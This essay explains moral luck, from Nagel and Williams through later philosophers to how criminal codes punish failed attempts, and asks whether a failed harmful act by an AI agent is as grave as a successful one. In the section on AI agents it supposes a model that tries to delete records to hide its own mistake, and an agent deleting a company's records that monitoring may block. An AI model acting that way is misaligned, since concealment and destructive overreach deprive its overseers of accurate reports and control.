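# Moral luck and whether failed AI misconduct is as grave as successful misconduct

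## What outcome luck is and why it matters for failed wrongdoing

The problem of moral luck is whether chance can change the moral judgment a person deserves. The standard example is a pair of shooters, whom Duff calls Pat and Jill in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). Each fires at a man, intending to kill him. Jill kills her victim, but Pat's victim moves and the bullet misses. Under English law, Jill is guilty of murder and receives a life sentence, while Pat is guilty only of attempted murder and probably receives a lighter sentence. Most legal systems make a similar distinction, according to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who objects to it. *Selling the Inchoate Mode* (Stanton-Ife, 2025) reviews his objections.

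Nothing in Pat's plan, beliefs or effort accounts for the difference. She missed because her victim moved suddenly, which was outside her control. Either her lighter sentence rests on something other than what she deserves, such as a policy about deterrence, or the victim's movement made her deserve less. It sounds odd to say that a victim's sidestep could improve the shooter's moral position, but people do seem to blame murderers more than those who tried to murder and missed.

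A similar puzzle now arises outside the criminal courts, because some AI systems act on computers and websites with little supervision. When one of them attempts a harmful action and fails, its developer has to decide whether to treat the attempt as seriously as if it had succeeded.

### Four kinds of luck and the control principle

Outcome luck, also called resultant luck, is luck in how an action turns out, given everything the agent intended, believed and did. It is one of four kinds of moral luck that Nagel (1979) listed in *Moral Luck*, which began as a reply to Bernard Williams's paper of the same name. The other three affect the agent or the action before the outcome occurs.

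Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who might have lived without harming anyone if the Nazis had never taken power in Germany. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. An envious man may congratulate his rivals warmly and still hate their success, and people think worse of him for his envy even though he largely did not choose it. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If a chain of causes that began before Jill's birth led to her decision to fire, then the decision was in that sense not up to her. This is the problem of free will, and some philosophers think that circumstantial and constitutive luck already cover causal luck.

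All four kinds conflict with the control principle, the claim that people can be morally assessed only for what was under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) adds the corollary that two agents should not receive different moral assessments if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control. Simple cases support both claims. If a woman steps on someone's toes because another person pushed her, we feel less inclined to blame her. If two careful drivers take the same road and a dog runs in front of only one of them, the driver who kills the dog seems no worse than the other.

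The corollary implies that Pat and Jill deserve the same moral assessment. The case remains a problem because many people accept the principle in the abstract but resist that verdict. Nagel thought that applying the principle consistently to all four kinds of luck would leave almost nothing to judge, and other philosophers have tried in several ways to avoid that conclusion.

Outcome luck matters most for failed wrongdoing because comparing Pat and Jill holds everything about the agent fixed. Real cases rarely do. If a police officer grabs Pat's arm while she is still raising the gun, chance has interrupted her act as well as prevented its result, and nobody knows for certain that she would have pulled the trigger.

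### Culpability, attempts and recklessness

Culpability is how blameworthy an agent is for its choice, given what it intended, knew and risked. The American *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have drawn on in writing their criminal law, recognises four kinds. A person acts purposely when he aims to cause a result, and knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. A driver who speeds through a red light to save two minutes, knowing she might hit someone but not wanting to, is reckless.

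An attempt is conduct aimed at a wrongful result that does not come about. Thinking about a crime, or buying a map of the victim's street, is usually not enough. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an intent to commit the offence and an act "more than merely preparatory" to it. The American *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt* refers instead to a "substantial step" in a planned course of conduct. It also covers someone who acts believing that he has done all he needs to do to cause the forbidden result, even if that result is not his purpose. This would include a man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money, certain that the pilot will die, if the pilot survived.

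Because attempts normally require intention, outcome luck can matter even more to reckless people than to Pat. In Duff's example, a person who recklessly wounds another commits an offence under English law. A person who takes exactly the same risk and wounds nobody is not guilty even of attempted wounding, though she may have committed a lesser offence such as dangerous driving. Good luck may therefore leave a reckless person with very little criminal liability, while Pat is still guilty of a different serious crime.

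### How attempts fail

Duff separates complete attempts from incomplete ones. In a complete attempt, the agent does everything it planned to do but the intended result does not follow, as when Pat pulls the trigger and the bullet misses. In an incomplete attempt, the agent gives up or is stopped before taking its last planned step. Complete attempts pose the puzzle of luck most sharply because the agent has no chance left to change its mind. With an incomplete attempt, we can always doubt whether the agent would have gone through with it.

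Failures can be classified separately by their cause. Interception means that a person or safeguard stopped the action, and incapacity means that the agent was unable to carry it out. Some failures are neither, such as Pat's, which happened because her victim moved. The examples below are hypothetical, apart from the bird and the bullet-proof vest, which come from Nagel.

| Cause of failure | A shooter | An AI agent trying to delete a company's records |
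|---|---|---|
| Chance | A bird flies into the path of the bullet | The storage server happens to be offline |
| Interception | The victim's bullet-proof vest stops the bullet | Monitoring software blocks the command |
| Incapacity | The shooter cannot aim well enough to hit anyone | The agent writes a command that does not work |

Philosophers in this debate define luck by the agent's lack of control, so an interception counts as luck for the agent even though someone designed the vest or the monitoring software to cause it. The shooter did not control whether her victim was wearing a vest, just as she would not have controlled whether a bird flew into the bullet's path.

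Incapacity is harder to classify. Nagel puts a person's capacities under constitutive luck, so a shot that misses through poor aim reflects something about the shooter as well as the world. Duff leaves such cases out of his main argument because he wants to know whether success or failure matters in itself, and the agent's incompetence would complicate the comparison. Under English law, a person can still be guilty of an attempt that could never have succeeded. One of Duff's examples is a man who tries to refine cocaine from a powder that could not have produced any.

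A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whether or not anyone was culpable. Some near misses are failed attempts at wrongdoing, but others are accidents, as when two aircraft nearly collide because someone misread an instruction. An attempt can also fail without being a near miss. The would-be cocaine maker attempted a crime but was never close to producing the drug.

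### Subjectivism and objectivism

Criminal theorists call the two main positions on Pat and Jill subjectivism and objectivism. Subjectivism is the view that punishment should depend on the agent's choices and beliefs, not on the results. Objectivism is the view that the harm done adds to what the agent deserves. The labels refer to what the agent took herself to be doing and what in fact happened, not to whether moral truths are objective.

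Subjectivists think the law should give Pat and Jill the same sentence, because the two did the same thing in every respect that affects what they deserve. That need not mean leniency for Jill, since a legislature could just as well raise the penalty for attempted murder. Stanton-Ife reports that the legal philosopher Michael Moore, an objectivist, holds that causing a harm makes a defendant more blameworthy if the defendant is already blameworthy for trying to cause it or for risking it. Objectivists do not claim that harm alone makes someone blameworthy, and Moore's claim does not apply to a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own.

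### Why the puzzle arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model combined with other software, that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems with ones that only answer questions or ask permission at each step. The actions can be as small as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for a user, two examples in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). An agent managing someone's correspondence might read a message, look up a calendar, write a reply and send it, and repeat this dozens of times an hour. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it can do most tasks independently, break a high-level objective into smaller goals, and change its surroundings through software tools.

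Companies released many more AI agents in 2025, with more autonomy, and the growth continued into early 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An agent that can send messages and run commands can also do damage, and whether it does often depends on things outside the agent, such as whether someone forgot to change a password or whether a monitor was switched on that day. Some harmful actions by AI agents in 2026 reached their targets and others did not.

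Suppose two copies of one model receive the same instructions, and each tries to delete records that would expose a mistake it has made. One copy succeeds because the records are unprotected, while an access check blocks the same command from the other. This pair is closer to the philosophers' example than any two people could be, because both copies are the same model. If the developer withdraws the model after the deletion but only notes the blocked command, its policy has the same structure as the law on Pat and Jill, and it is fair to ask what justifies the difference.

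Pat has intentions and can deserve blame, but it is uncertain whether either is fully true of an AI agent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier experiments in which participants attributed wrongness, blame and even guilty states of mind to machines. Those experiments do not settle whether the participants were right. In a more modest sense, an AI agent's intention is the goal that its actions and any recorded reasoning point to, and its belief is the information it acts on. These definitions are enough to describe a failed action as an attempt, but they leave open whether the agent deserves blame.

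Luck also affects the people who put an agent to work. Baum and colleagues consider a person who sets rules for an agent in advance because she cannot check every action as it happens. Luck then partly determines whether her rules cover the situations the agent later meets. A developer whose safeguard stops a harmful action may have planned well, or may have been lucky that the agent tried the one route the safeguard covered.

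### What "as grave" can mean

The question of whether a failed wrong should count as gravely as a successful one combines at least four questions, and a person can answer yes to some and no to others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes judgments about states of affairs from judgments about whether an action was right or wrong. Both sides of the dispute agree that a death is a worse state of affairs than a bullet in a wall. But that alone doesn't show that killing someone is a worse act than firing at him with the same aim and missing, which requires a further argument.

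The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of an agent's responsibility from its degree. Jill is responsible for a death and Pat is not, so Jill is responsible for more things, but it does not follow that she is more to blame. The legal theorist Andrew Simester, whom Stanton-Ife discusses, similarly distinguishes being "more culpable" from being "culpable for more". In his example, a man takes an unconscionable risk with his baby's life. If the baby drowns, the man is culpable for the death as well as the risk, but on Simester's view he is no more culpable than if the baby had lived.

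An act can be evidence of how the agent will behave in future, and this evidence can be assessed without deciding how much the agent is to blame. A failed murderer may try again. *§ 27.05 Mens Rea of Criminal Attempts*, part of a criminal-law treatise, sets out one argument for confining attempts to intentional conduct, which is that a person who meant to commit a crime and failed remains a threat, while a reckless person is less likely to be one. Success can also be evidence, because it is some sign that the agent had a fully formed plan and was committed to it. The cause of a failure matters more for predicting future conduct than it may for culpability. If an AI agent's attack fails only because the agent wrote faulty code, the developer has learned something about the system's present skill and should not assume that a more skilled successor would fail in the same way.

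Punishment is only one possible response to wrongdoing. Duff points out that an attacker who injures his victim owes compensation, while one who causes no such injury does not, whatever one thinks about their sentences. He also separates the question of what is just from that of what would reduce crime. Baum and colleagues distinguish owing others an explanation from deserving their blame, so a person who deployed an agent may have to account for what it did even if she was not at fault. Options for the agent itself include retraining it, restricting what it can access and withdrawing it from use. A developer could have good reason to do any of these after a failed attack without having decided whether the agent can be blameworthy at all.

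## Nagel's drivers and Williams's lorry driver

The modern debate about cases like Pat and Jill began with papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote for a 1976 symposium. Nagel published a revised version of his in 1979, and Williams in 1981. Both papers discuss a driver who runs over a child, but Nagel's argument relies on a careless driver, while Williams's driver is blameless. Lang (2018) says in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that most later work addresses Nagel's problem.

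### Nagel's argument

Nagel imagines a driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If he never has to brake suddenly, he has only a little negligence to blame himself for. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, although he was equally negligent in both cases. If we imagine two drivers, one for each outcome, the argument runs as follows.

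1. People can be morally assessed only for what was under their control. This is the control principle.
2. Two drivers neglect their brakes to the same degree. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other driver meets nobody.
3. Neither driver controls whether a child runs into the road.
4. We blame the driver who kills the child much more than the other.
5. So either we are wrong to blame him more or the control principle is false.
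6. If we keep the principle, we must disregard the death and assess both drivers only for neglecting their brakes.
7. But whether someone neglects his brakes also depends on things he does not control, such as his temperament, his circumstances and the earlier causes of his choices.
8. If we apply the principle consistently, we must disregard those as well, and nothing is left to assess.

One objection to step 4 is that the harsher judgment is only a shock that wears off. Nagel answers with the example of a person who has carelessly left a baby in a bath with the water running. As she runs upstairs, she already knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it has not. Because she can state both verdicts before she knows the outcome, Nagel concludes that they are real moral judgments and not passing reactions. The example shows that the verdicts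 are stable, but they could still be mistaken.

Nagel finds the same pattern in politics. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, Neville Chamberlain's agreement at Munich would still have betrayed the Czechs, but it would not have been the moral disaster that people now remember.

The other option is to give up the control principle. Nagel thinks we cannot discard it like a failed hypothesis, because we did not arrive at it by generalising from a few easy cases. Whenever we notice another way in which someone lacked control, that lack itself seems to weaken our grounds for judging him. Nagel compares this with scepticism about knowledge, in which ordinary standards for justified belief, applied consistently, seem to rule out knowing anything.

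Judging only what goes on in a person's mind does not avoid luck either. Nagel credits Feinberg with observing that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as easily as something can interfere with a bullet. By the end of Nagel's argument, the area of genuine agency has shrunk to what he calls an "extensionless point".

Nagel thinks we see our actions in two incompatible ways, from the inside as things we do and from the outside as events among others, with causes and effects. We can regret an event, but we can't blame it. He considers insisting that a murderer is responsible for the murder he committed, whatever luck contributed to it, but objects that this doesn't explain why the control principle seemed convincing. He offers no solution.

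### The lorry driver and agent-regret

The lorry driver in Williams's *Moral Luck* runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams says the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. He calls this feeling agent-regret, which a person can feel only about his own past actions, including unintentional ones. It involves the thought that he might have acted otherwise, and often a wish to make amends. Other people will rightly try to console the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted the consolation too easily.

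Williams offers a test for distinguishing agent-regret from merely accepting that one ought to pay. Suppose an insurance company compensates the victim, and someone else paid the premiums. If this would settle the agent's unease, he was treating the harm as a cost that it was fair for him to bear. Most people could feel that way about a broken fence. A driver who has killed a child may still want to do something for the family, even though he knows nothing could compensate them.

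In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) takes Williams to expect something like self-reproach from the driver, and questions whether that feeling makes sense in someone who did nothing wrong. Williams admits that it can become excessive, but thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to feel it. Nagel says a faultless driver will feel terrible but need not reproach himself, so his case is not one of moral bad luck. On Nagel's reading, the lorry driver is no counterexample to the control principle. But the case does suggest that causing harm can affect what a person should feel and do without affecting how much blame he deserves, and some replies to Nagel depend on that possibility.

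### Gauguin and Williams's different target

Williams's main example is a simplified version of Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to become a painter even though he cares about their claims on him. No one can know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, and that no moral rule could have justified it in advance. A rule that excused anyone convinced of his own greatness would excuse the deluded. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable would not help, because it is absurd to imagine Gauguin consulting professors of art before he leaves.

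How Gauguin fails also matters. If an injury on the journey to Tahiti stops him from painting again, he never finds out whether he was wrong to go. If he paints and turns out to have little talent, the project itself has failed and he is unjustified. Williams says success can justify Gauguin in his own eyes because his life would then take much of its meaning from the painting, so he could not deeply regret the decision that led to it. His family could still justifiably complain.

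Nagel replied in a footnote that the example shows only that Gauguin's deepest feelings about his decision need not be moral. He argued that if success justified Gauguin morally, it would already have been true when he left that he would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not.

Lang explains that Nagel and Williams seem to talk past each other because Nagel is concerned with how much blame a person deserves, and Williams with whether moral assessment applies to a person in the usual way at all. Williams attacks the Kantian idea that moral worth depends only on the will and is therefore equally available to everyone, however unlucky. He thinks this idea consoles people for the world's unfairness, but only if moral worth matters more than any other kind of value. In a 1993 postscript, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Williams accepted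 that morality in this sense excludes luck and concluded that we should care more about the wider question of how to live. He could therefore keep something like the control principle while giving morality a smaller place.

Lang considers six readings of Gauguin's justification and finds problems with all of them. On the most refined reading, success changes Gauguin's outlook so that he no longer regrets his decision overall. But a painter who achieves very little might also come to feel the attempt was worthwhile, and his change of heart would hardly show that morality had no claim on him.

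We also learn little about Pat and Jill from the example, because nobody thinks that killing her victim gives Jill a justification. Williams himself says that people judge most of their past decisions by how well they deliberated, since they will face similar choices again. Success does not excuse a trustee who gambles with children's money, even if the children receive all the winnings.

### Adam Smith on why we judge by results

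In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith held that praise and blame ultimately belong to the intention behind an action. He observed, in a passage that Nagel quotes, that everyone accepts this rule in the abstract but hardly anyone's feelings follow it in particular cases.

Smith traced the discrepancy to gratitude and resentment, which begin as reactions to whatever causes us pleasure or pain. This is why we can be briefly angry with a stone that hurts us. We learn on reflection to direct these feelings at people who meant to help or harm us, but an intention that has no effect still moves us less than one that does.

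Smith also thought this irregularity was useful. If we resented harmful intentions as strongly as harmful acts, we would search for them in people who had done nothing, and every court would become an inquisition. People who feel implicated in harm they cause by accident also have a reason to take care around others. David Friedman notes in *Moral Luck: Part II* that Smith even saw this error as evidence of divine benevolence. The argument about inquisitions is a good reason not to punish mere thoughts, but a much weaker reason to distinguish Pat from Jill, since both fired a gun at someone.

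### Outcomes as evidence of fault

Norvin Richards (1986) defended a different explanation of why we judge by results. We rarely know exactly what a person intended or how committed she was, and the result gives us some evidence. If we knew that two shooters had the same intention and resolve, we would have no reason to treat them differently.

Richards applied the same reasoning to circumstantial luck. Suppose a German with the character of a Nazi collaborator moved to Argentina in 1929 and lived there harmlessly. Richards thinks the man deserves to be judged by what he would have done in Germany, and that we hesitate only because we cannot be sure what he would have done.

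This reply works better for shooters than for drivers. A miss can leave doubt about whether Pat was trying to kill, but a child's running into the road is no evidence of how long ago the driver had his brakes checked. Although a fatal crash may prompt an investigation that uncovers the neglect, once we know about both drivers' brakes, the death is no further evidence of how careless either of them was. Richards can therefore explain why people often judge by results, but his view implies that they should stop once they know the facts. Consistent with this, people in some experiments tend to blame two such agents equally when they compare them side by side.

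The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the reply is hard to extend to luck in character. If we condemn someone's envy itself, we cannot say that we are only using it as evidence of some other fault.

### More to answer for but no more blame

Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility offers another way to treat Pat and Jill equally, because on his view the death adds only to the scope of Jill's responsibility. *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm* (Tiffany, 2023) quotes his argument that a killer directly controls only what she does, and that the death follows without any further exercise of her freedom. If responsibility depends on freedom, the death cannot make her more responsible.

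Zimmerman then applies the same reasoning to the other kinds of luck. In his example, George kills Henry after Henry insults him. Georg does not kill Henrik, but only because he is too timid or too thick-skinned, or because he is deaf and never hears Henrik's insults. If Georg would freely have killed Henrik without that obstacle, Zimmerman considers him as culpable as George, even if he never planned or attempted anything and is not responsible for any act or event.

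Few philosophers have agreed with him on this. One objection is that there may be no fact about what Georg would freely have done in circumstances that never arose. Hanna (2014), in *Moral Luck Defended*, rejects the verdict itself. He imagines Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia and never developed the traits needed to resist tyranny. She would collaborate under a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna does not think this makes her as culpable as someone who actually collaborated. Tiffany finds it hard even to understand how a person could be blameworthy without being blameworthy for something.

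Zimmerman concedes that he may not be able to remove luck entirely, because if a trait is essential to who Georg is, it makes no sense to ask what Georg would have done without it. Zimmerman's view is consistent, but it implies that nearly everyone shares the guilt of crimes they have never thought of committing.

### Taking the harm upon oneself

Susan Wolf (2001) accepts that two equally careless drivers are equally blameworthy even if only one of them kills a child, but she thinks the one who does should feel worse and do more to make amends. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even consequences for which one is not strictly to blame. She compares it with generosity, because a person who has it is willing to give more than justice requires. On her view, something is wrong with the driver who killed the child if he goes home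 untroubled, even if he is right that he was no more careless than thousands of other people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two objections. Michael Moore argues that if we admit people should blame themselves more when they cause more harm, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. His argument assumes that the unlucky driver owes additional self-blame. Williams's example suggests that the unlucky driver may owe something else, since the lorry driver should also feel involved in the child's death but deserves no blame for it.

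Darren Domsky's objection is harder to answer. He points out that we judge the unlucky driver to be more blameworthy, as well as wanting him to judge himself more severely. Wolf can reply that we confuse two judgments, but she must then explain why the confusion is so common. Smith's account of resentment is one possible explanation.

Margaret Urban Walker (1991) starts from a similar observation and rejects the control principle. She argues that people who accepted responsibility only for what they controlled could not be relied on to care for others or repair damage. But a person can have a duty to help a friend whose troubles she did not cause, and we can explain that duty without blaming her for them. Walker's point seems to support Wolf at least as well as it supports moral luck.

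### Denying moral luck altogether

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor reject moral luck more generally. Hanna reports that they agree with Zimmerman about a case similar to Georg's. They accept that people do not usually judge a would-be killer as harshly as a killer, and may hesitate to do so even in an idealised example. They attribute this to the difficulty of knowing what someone would have done. Jenny's case is therefore a problem for their view too, because Hanna stipulates what Jenny would have done, and many readers will still not regard her as a collaborator.

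Enoch later gave a separate argument against outcome luck that does not depend on such hypothetical facts. A basketball coach must choose who will take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the probabilities available to her, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch argues that moral judgment can work the same way, by assessing how well a person chose given the situation she faced. He adds that such judgments are useful because the quality of a choice predicts future conduct better than a single result does.

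The coach's choice also fits what Williams says about decisions that belong to a continuing series, so the two philosophers need not disagree about it, even though they disagree about Gauguin. Her example shows that an assessment can be free of outcome luck, but not that blame must be. The usefulness of predicting conduct is a weak argument against someone who thinks blame is about what a person has already done.

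A more recent argument by Matt Talbert (2024), which the Stanford Encyclopedia included in its January 2025 revision, compares two cases in which two assassins shoot the same victim. In one, either bullet would have been enough to kill him, and in the other he is so hardy that it takes both. Theories of causation disagree about in which case each assassin contributes more to the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we would need to settle that dispute before we could say how blameworthy the assassins are. He infers that the size of a person's causal contribution does not affect her degree of blame, and that the outcome therefore does not affect it either. Someone could reject the last step by holding that it matters whether a person caused a death, but not how much she contributed to it.

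### The case for outcome luck

Moore defends outcome luck partly by rejecting Nagel's use of the words "luck" and "control". In ordinary speech, we don't call a shooter who hits his target lucky merely because no hurricane blew the bullet off course. Moore describes a killer who checks his bullets, tests the gun, keeps help away from the victim and then fires at point-blank range. It would be strange to deny that this man controlled whether his victim died. The example shows that he could have prevented the death by not firing. But Pat had that kind of control too, and neither she nor Jill controlled the fact that one bullet missed and the other hit.

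Michael Otsuka (2009) compares wrongdoing with gambling. He argues that a person is blameworthy only if she could have avoided blame entirely, but once she takes a wrongful risk, how much blame she deserves can depend on how it turns out. This distinguishes Nagel's careless driver from Williams's blameless one. It is less clear that it distinguishes between the two careless drivers, who took the same risk. The comparison explains why the driver who causes harm should bear the consequences, a conclusion Wolf could also accept.

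Tiffany's defence is the most detailed. He borrows a formula from Robert Nozick and David Brink:

**B ∝ D, where D = W × R**

B is the appropriate blame, D is what the person deserves, W is how wrong the act was, and R is how responsible she was for it, from 0 for a full excuse to 1 for full responsibility. Tiffany does not think anyone could calculate these values precisely. He uses the formula to separate two questions that Zimmerman treats as one. Zimmerman argues that a death does not increase the killer's control, and so does not increase R, but this leaves open whether the death increases W.

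Tiffany supports the distinction with a third shooter, who has the same control as Pat and Jill but intends only to wound. She is less blameworthy than they are, so something besides control must affect blame. A subjectivist can agree and say that this other factor is intention, since Pat and Jill have the same intention and it is worse than the third shooter's. Tiffany admits that he has no argument against the strictest version of this view, on which people are blameworthy only for their intentions and attitudes. He objects that it requires a large revision of ordinary thought, since we normally think we blame people for what they do, including killing.

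Tiffany's positive case rests on the victim's point of view. In his example, two shooters each aim at a different dancer's leg. One dancer is hit and loses her career, while a falling chandelier saves the other, who later becomes a principal dancer. Tiffany thinks the injured dancer can justifiably feel far more resentment. It seems right that she has more to resent, because she has lost the work that gave her life meaning. But Zimmerman would say her attacker has more to answer for, and Wolf would say her attacker owes her more. Neither has to conclude from the example that her attacker deserves more blame.

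### The regress from outcomes to opportunity and character

Many philosophers reject outcome luck but accept that circumstances and character can affect what people deserve. They must explain why a lack of control matters in one case and not in the others. Robert Hartman (2017) develops this objection with three would-be murderers who have the same intention and plan. Sneezy sneezes and cannot pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman argues that if chance makes Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target, we have reason by analogy to think it makes Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

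One answer is that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy. The intuition that circumstances matter is much stronger when we compare the collaborator with the man who left for Argentina, but that pair is not much like the shooters, because the emigrant never formed a plan to harm anyone. Eduardo Rivera-López (2016) answers that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible without it, and that we need it for circumstances but not for outcomes. Hartman replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove.

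Philip Swenson (2022) tries to show that luck in opportunity need not be unfair. In his example, Alice comes across a drowning child and Claire, on a similar walk, meets nobody. Alice has a 90% chance of completing the rescue, which would earn her 10 units of praise, and would deserve 90 units of blame if she did not. Her expected desert is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's, and her own free choice determines whether she earns the praise or the blame. The two careless drivers also have equal expected desert before the child appears, even if outcomes affect what they deserve. So equal expectations alone cannot exclude outcome luck, and Swenson needs his requirement that a free choice make the difference to exclude it.

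Andrew Khoury gives a more direct reason for drawing the line at outcomes. He argues that circumstances and upbringing affect blame by affecting the quality of a person's will, whereas a bullet's flight happens too late to affect it. Tiffany replies with a case of an incomplete attempt, in which a woman determined to kill begins to track her victim's daily routine, but the police arrest her on an unrelated charge. If she would have gone through with the murder, her will was as bad as that of someone who fired and missed. Tiffany still finds it deeply counterintuitive to blame her as much, and concludes that blame cannot depend only on the quality of her will.

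Khoury's side can reasonably answer that the woman who fired had passed up every opportunity to stop, while the woman who was arrested still had many ahead of her. Tiffany himself accepts that someone can be fully determined at one moment and abandon the plan later. Blame could therefore depend on the choices a person has actually made. On that view, Pat and Jill are equally blameworthy because they made the same choices, and the arrested woman is less blameworthy because she made fewer.

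This answer gives up the unrestricted control principle, since the police arrived early by luck. It keeps only the narrower claim that results do not affect blame once a person has made her choice. Tiffany would object that this simply assumes that harm cannot make an act more wrong, and the regress argument does not settle that disagreement. The narrower claim also needs an account of when a choice is complete. Sneezy had decided to fire but had not moved her finger, so whether she is as blameworthy as Off-Target depends on whether the decision or the movement counts as her last choice.

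## How criminal codes punish attempts

Legislatures must set a penalty for Pat even though philosophers disagree about what she deserves. Some codes require a lower sentence for her than for Jill, others leave the reduction to the judge, and a few set the same maximum for both women. To compare the codes, suppose Pat is an adult with no earlier convictions who planned the killing, and her bullet hit nobody. Her attempt was complete, so no code can reduce her sentence for stopping early.

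### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures. Under section 5.05, an attempt is a crime of "the same grade and degree" as the offence attempted, so a burglar who cannot force the window open faces the same maximum sentence as one who gets in. But an attempt to commit a first-degree felony, the gravest class, counts only as a second-degree felony. Murder is a first-degree felony, so under the 1962 text Jill faces life imprisonment for murder, or death in states that use it, while Pat's ordinary maximum for attempted murder is ten years.

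The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #13* (2017) reprints a 1961 argument by Herbert Wechsler, the Code's chief drafter, and his colleagues. They argued that if a sentence depends on how antisocial the offender's disposition is and how much correction he needs, it should make little difference whether his plan worked. Only general deterrence, or discouraging other people, could justify a distinction. Anyone who attempts murder has already ignored the penalty for murder, so an equally heavy penalty for failing would add little deterrence. A legislature can therefore reserve its most severe sentences for completed crimes without losing much protection.

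These reasons do not rely on the control principle, because Wechsler and his colleagues were asking what treatment Pat and Jill need, and their answer would be the same even if Jill deserved more blame. vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a textbook chapter, similarly attributes the Code's law of attempts to the aim of correcting people who have shown that they are prone to dangerous crime.

The argument about deterrence seems to apply more widely than the drafters wanted, because a failed thief has also ignored the penalty for theft. They could reply that economising on punishment matters most where sentences are longest. The legal scholar Paul Robinson, whom the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission quotes, suspects the drafters also had a political motive. He thinks they compromised on crimes such as homicide because the public would have noticed and disliked their view that results are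 irrelevant.

Section 5.05 also lets a court reduce the grade of an attempt, or in extreme cases dismiss the charge, if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the offender is a danger to the public. A man who tries to kill his neighbour by sticking pins in a doll might qualify. Pat would not qualify, because shooting at people is dangerous even when the shooter misses.

### American states and federal courts

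Most states did not adopt the Code's general rule. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission counted 36 American jurisdictions that punish most attempts less than completed offences and 14 that punish them equally, though it lists Wyoming twice among the 14. Some states class an attempt one grade below the completed offence, while others halve the maximum sentence.

States often make an exception for attempted murder, punishing it either less or more severely than their general rule for attempts would. Connecticut grades attempts the same as completed crimes, except that attempted class A felonies drop to class B, according to Justia's *Classification of attempt and conspiracy* (2013). California halves the prison term for most attempts but punishes attempted premeditated murder with life imprisonment with the possibility of parole.

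Not all of these differences reflect a theory of punishment. In the District of Columbia in 2017, the general maximum for attempted murder was five years, compared with life for murder. A separate offence of assault with intent to kill, which would cover Pat's shot, carried up to 15 years. The code also appeared to allow up to five years for attempting an assault that carried at most three years if it succeeded, though an earlier court decision suggested that judges could not impose more than three years for the attempt.

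The Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2020) explains that federal law mostly sets the same maximum sentence for an attempt as for the completed crime. The federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges on sentences below the maximum, generally take three levels off the score for an attempt. This shortens a long sentence by a little over a quarter. A defendant loses the reduction if she had done everything she believed necessary, or was about to when an arrest or something similar stopped her. Pat had already fired, so she would not get the reduction, whether she missed because of bad aim or because the victim moved suddenly.

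Attempted murder, however, has its own federal guideline. It puts a planned killing that fails at level 33, or about 11 to 14 years for a first offender, and the statutory maximum is 20 years. First-degree murder is at level 43, which means life in prison. The level for an attempt rises if the victim is seriously injured, so the outcome affects the recommended sentence even when the victim survives.

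### England and Wales

Under section 4 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person guilty of attempted murder is liable to "imprisonment for life". For other serious offences, an attempt carries the same maximum as the completed crime. But a judge must give Jill a life sentence for murder and need not give Pat one for attempted murder. The judge also sets the minimum time Jill must serve before she can be considered for release, and the usual starting point for a murder with a gun is 30 years.

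Pat's sentence depends mainly on a guideline from the Sentencing Council, the body that advises judges in England and Wales. Her use of a firearm puts her in the highest of four culpability categories. If her victim has no serious physical or psychological injury, the starting point is 25 years in custody, with a range of 20 to 30. A serious injury would raise the starting point to 30 years, and one that left the victim dependent on care for life would raise it to 35. Two people who fire with the same intention and fail to kill can therefore have starting points ten years apart because of where their bullets went.

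Culpability makes an even larger difference. Someone who tries to kill on the spur of the moment, without bringing a gun or knife to the scene, may have a starting point of ten years if the victim escapes serious injury. That is 15 years less than Pat's for the same degree of harm.

The law has also become harsher towards failed killers who cause no injury. Under the Sentencing Council's *Attempted murder* guideline of 2009, the most serious attempts had a starting point of 15 years if they caused little or no harm and 30 if they caused serious, long-term harm. Pat's shot would have counted among the most serious attempts because she used a gun. The current guideline, which Sentencing Council announcements date from July 2021, raises her starting point to 25 years and that of someone who causes the worst injuries to 35. Luck still affects the starting point, but the gap has narrowed from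 15 years to ten.

### Germany, France and Italy

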